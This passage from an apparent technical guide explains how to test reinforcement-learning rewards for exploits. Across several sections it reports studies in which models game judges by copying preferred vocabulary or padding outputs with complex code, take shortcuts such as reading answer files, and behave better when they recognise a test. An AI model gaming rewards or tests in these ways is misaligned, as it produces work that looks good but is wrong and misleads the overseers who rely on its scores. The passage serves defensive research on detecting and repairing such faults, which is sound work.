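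An automated search over prompts can test a reward in a similar way without training a model. Wahi reports that one prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system began to copy the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system became no more precise at finding defects, its actual job.

### Short training runs

Trial training runs take more compute but use the real optimizer. The designer trains several small models on the actual reward, saves copies along the way and scores each copy on the held-out measure. The reward fails the test if it keeps rising while the held-out measure stalls or falls.

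Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and science questions. For the reward, an inexpensive model graded each answer against a weighted checklist. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the weighted share of newly credited checklist items that three stronger judges all rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, quality peaked at step 200. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, and the decline did not show in its training reward.

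With a better grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. But judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. This resembles misweighting, since the checklist gave too little importance to some qualities. Held-out judges who used the same checklist would have missed the problem, so a held-out measure shouldn't weight qualities the same way the reward does.

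A trial run can also reveal an exploit nobody was looking for. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a set of tasks for AI agents, reports that an agent learned during training to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge model to accept wrong answers. An added style check stopped this in later runs.

Testing the model before training is no substitute for testing the reward with an optimizer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step computer tasks that they could solve honestly or by a shortcut, such as reading an answer file left nearby. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two models had the same initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly through reinforcement learning. They differ in other ways too, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

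The length of a trial matters as much as its size. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the training step at which at least half of a model's outputs would use a known exploit. Models that used the exploit more often before training didn't reliably reach that point sooner, and repeated runs of the same setup reached it at different steps. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the median step for a model with 4 billion with an average error of 11.3%. An estimate from five real runs of the larger model had an error of 23.5%. The method only works for exploits that researchers can already detect.

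Training runs are also the only way to test weights as the algorithm applies them, since GRPO can change their effective size. Raising and lowering each of three weights takes six versions plus a baseline. Verma's formula gives 16 runs per version to detect a five-point difference, or 112 runs in total. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so one run per version could reveal a 20-point jump. Deng and colleagues' 325 runs took about 9,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, or about 28 hours each.

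### What a clean result means

If the true rate of exploits is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 1% and N = 300, that chance is about 5%, so finding no exploit in 300 random runs puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, a system that gives a million answers a day could still produce 10,000 exploits daily. In general the bound is about 3/N, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without an exploit.

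That bound applies only to the same optimizer, the same search effort and the same kind of task. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, which put their rates below about 1.3%. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, their rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Neither increase is statistically clear by itself, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks. Those tasks took more steps to complete honestly, which may have made the shortcuts more attractive.

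The bound means even less for a directed search, because one attacker's attempts aren't random draws from everything an optimizer might try. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28 or 29 of Rajan's 49 bugs in each of three runs, and for 35 across all three. So each run missed at least a sixth of the bugs that the same attacker could exploit.

One way to judge a search is to plant faults and count how many it finds. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes tasks with built-in exploits whose use a program can confirm. If a search finds only three of ten planted faults, a clean result elsewhere is weak evidence that no faults exist there. The share found also estimates the chance of detection needed for the earlier calculation about quiet training runs, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

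A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 5% of ordinary runs but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. The measured rate would be 1%. Thaman didn't mention evaluation in the instructions to the models, but also didn't examine whether the models recognized they were being tested anyway.

This problem affects directed search less because testers ask the model to cheat, although a model could still hold back. Directed search shows whether an exploit exists, while a benchmark shows how often a model uses one without being asked. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompting the agents to care about valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

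### From weaker models to stronger ones

Results from small models sometimes hold for larger ones. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters and found nearly the same growth in wrongly credited items as with 7 billion. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same distance from the original model.

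Other results depend on model size. In one coding environment, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size, with rates of 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a training method that reduced reward hacking in 58% of cases with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. At 70 billion, the method reduced hacking in none of ten runs and increased it on average. Pan and colleagues also found that behavior shifted suddenly with network size.

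A failure with a small model is more informative than a success, because it shows that the reward has a fault whatever a larger model would do, while a success may only mean that the model wasn't capable enough to find one. Testing several sizes helps if the results show a trend, but behavior could still change abruptly in models larger than those tested. The designer should at least use the strongest available model for the directed search for faults, even if that model is too expensive to train.

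### After a failed test

The right response depends on what failed, and each one requires further tests:

| Response | When it fits | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weights | The reward has the right parts, and people's choices support other weights | Best-of-n on stored outputs, then a training run |
| Change the reward's form | No acceptable weights work | Everything, since a new form can create new exploits |
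| Cap one part's payout | One part can earn too much | Best-of-n and directed search, then a training run |
| Stop training earlier | Quality peaks and then falls | The chosen copy of the model, on new held-out prompts |
| Withhold deployment | No repair passes | Any later version, before its release |

A cap can make the weights easier to set. In the earlier boat race, a boat that races properly hits 20 blocks worth 10 points each, while one that circles for five minutes earns 900 points. If block points are capped at 200, circling earns no more from blocks than racing does, so any positive reward for finishing makes racing better, however long the game lasts. A correctness gate like Verma's changes the form of the reward more than a cap does, so it needs more testing.

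A repair may fail or cause new errors. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the correct fix. Another model judged seven of the tasks repaired, but only one was.

Zeng and colleagues did better by repeating the cycle. One model attacked the checker, a second role repaired it, and the attack then started again on the repaired version. They used a weaker model for this work and then measured how often the stronger Claude Opus 5 could cheat on 102 tasks:

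| What the attacker had | Success before repairs | Success after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Hints from publicly known exploits | 95.4% | 5.2% |
| The checker's code | 99.3% | 63.1% |

The honest success rate fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%. The repairs helped a great deal against attackers who couldn't read the checker, but a designer who tested only with public hints would have badly overestimated the protection.

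The simplest response is to stop training early, but the stopping step from one trial can't safely be reused in the next, because Deng and colleagues found that the step at which a takeover occurs varies between identical runs. The designer should keep measuring held-out quality during the real run and stop when it falls. If that takes too many resources, the designer can use a less demanding signal from Mahmoud and colleagues, which compares the probability the model assigns to its own checklist-guided answers with and without the checklist in context. In all four of their main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the judges' scores.

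Repeated testing also makes the held-out measure less reliable. If a designer tries 20 equally good rewards and scores each on a separate sample of 500 questions, with accuracy around 50%, the highest-scoring one will look about four points better than it is because of the optimizer's curse. Revising a reward until it passes has a similar effect, so the final version needs a test on questions not used in the revisions.
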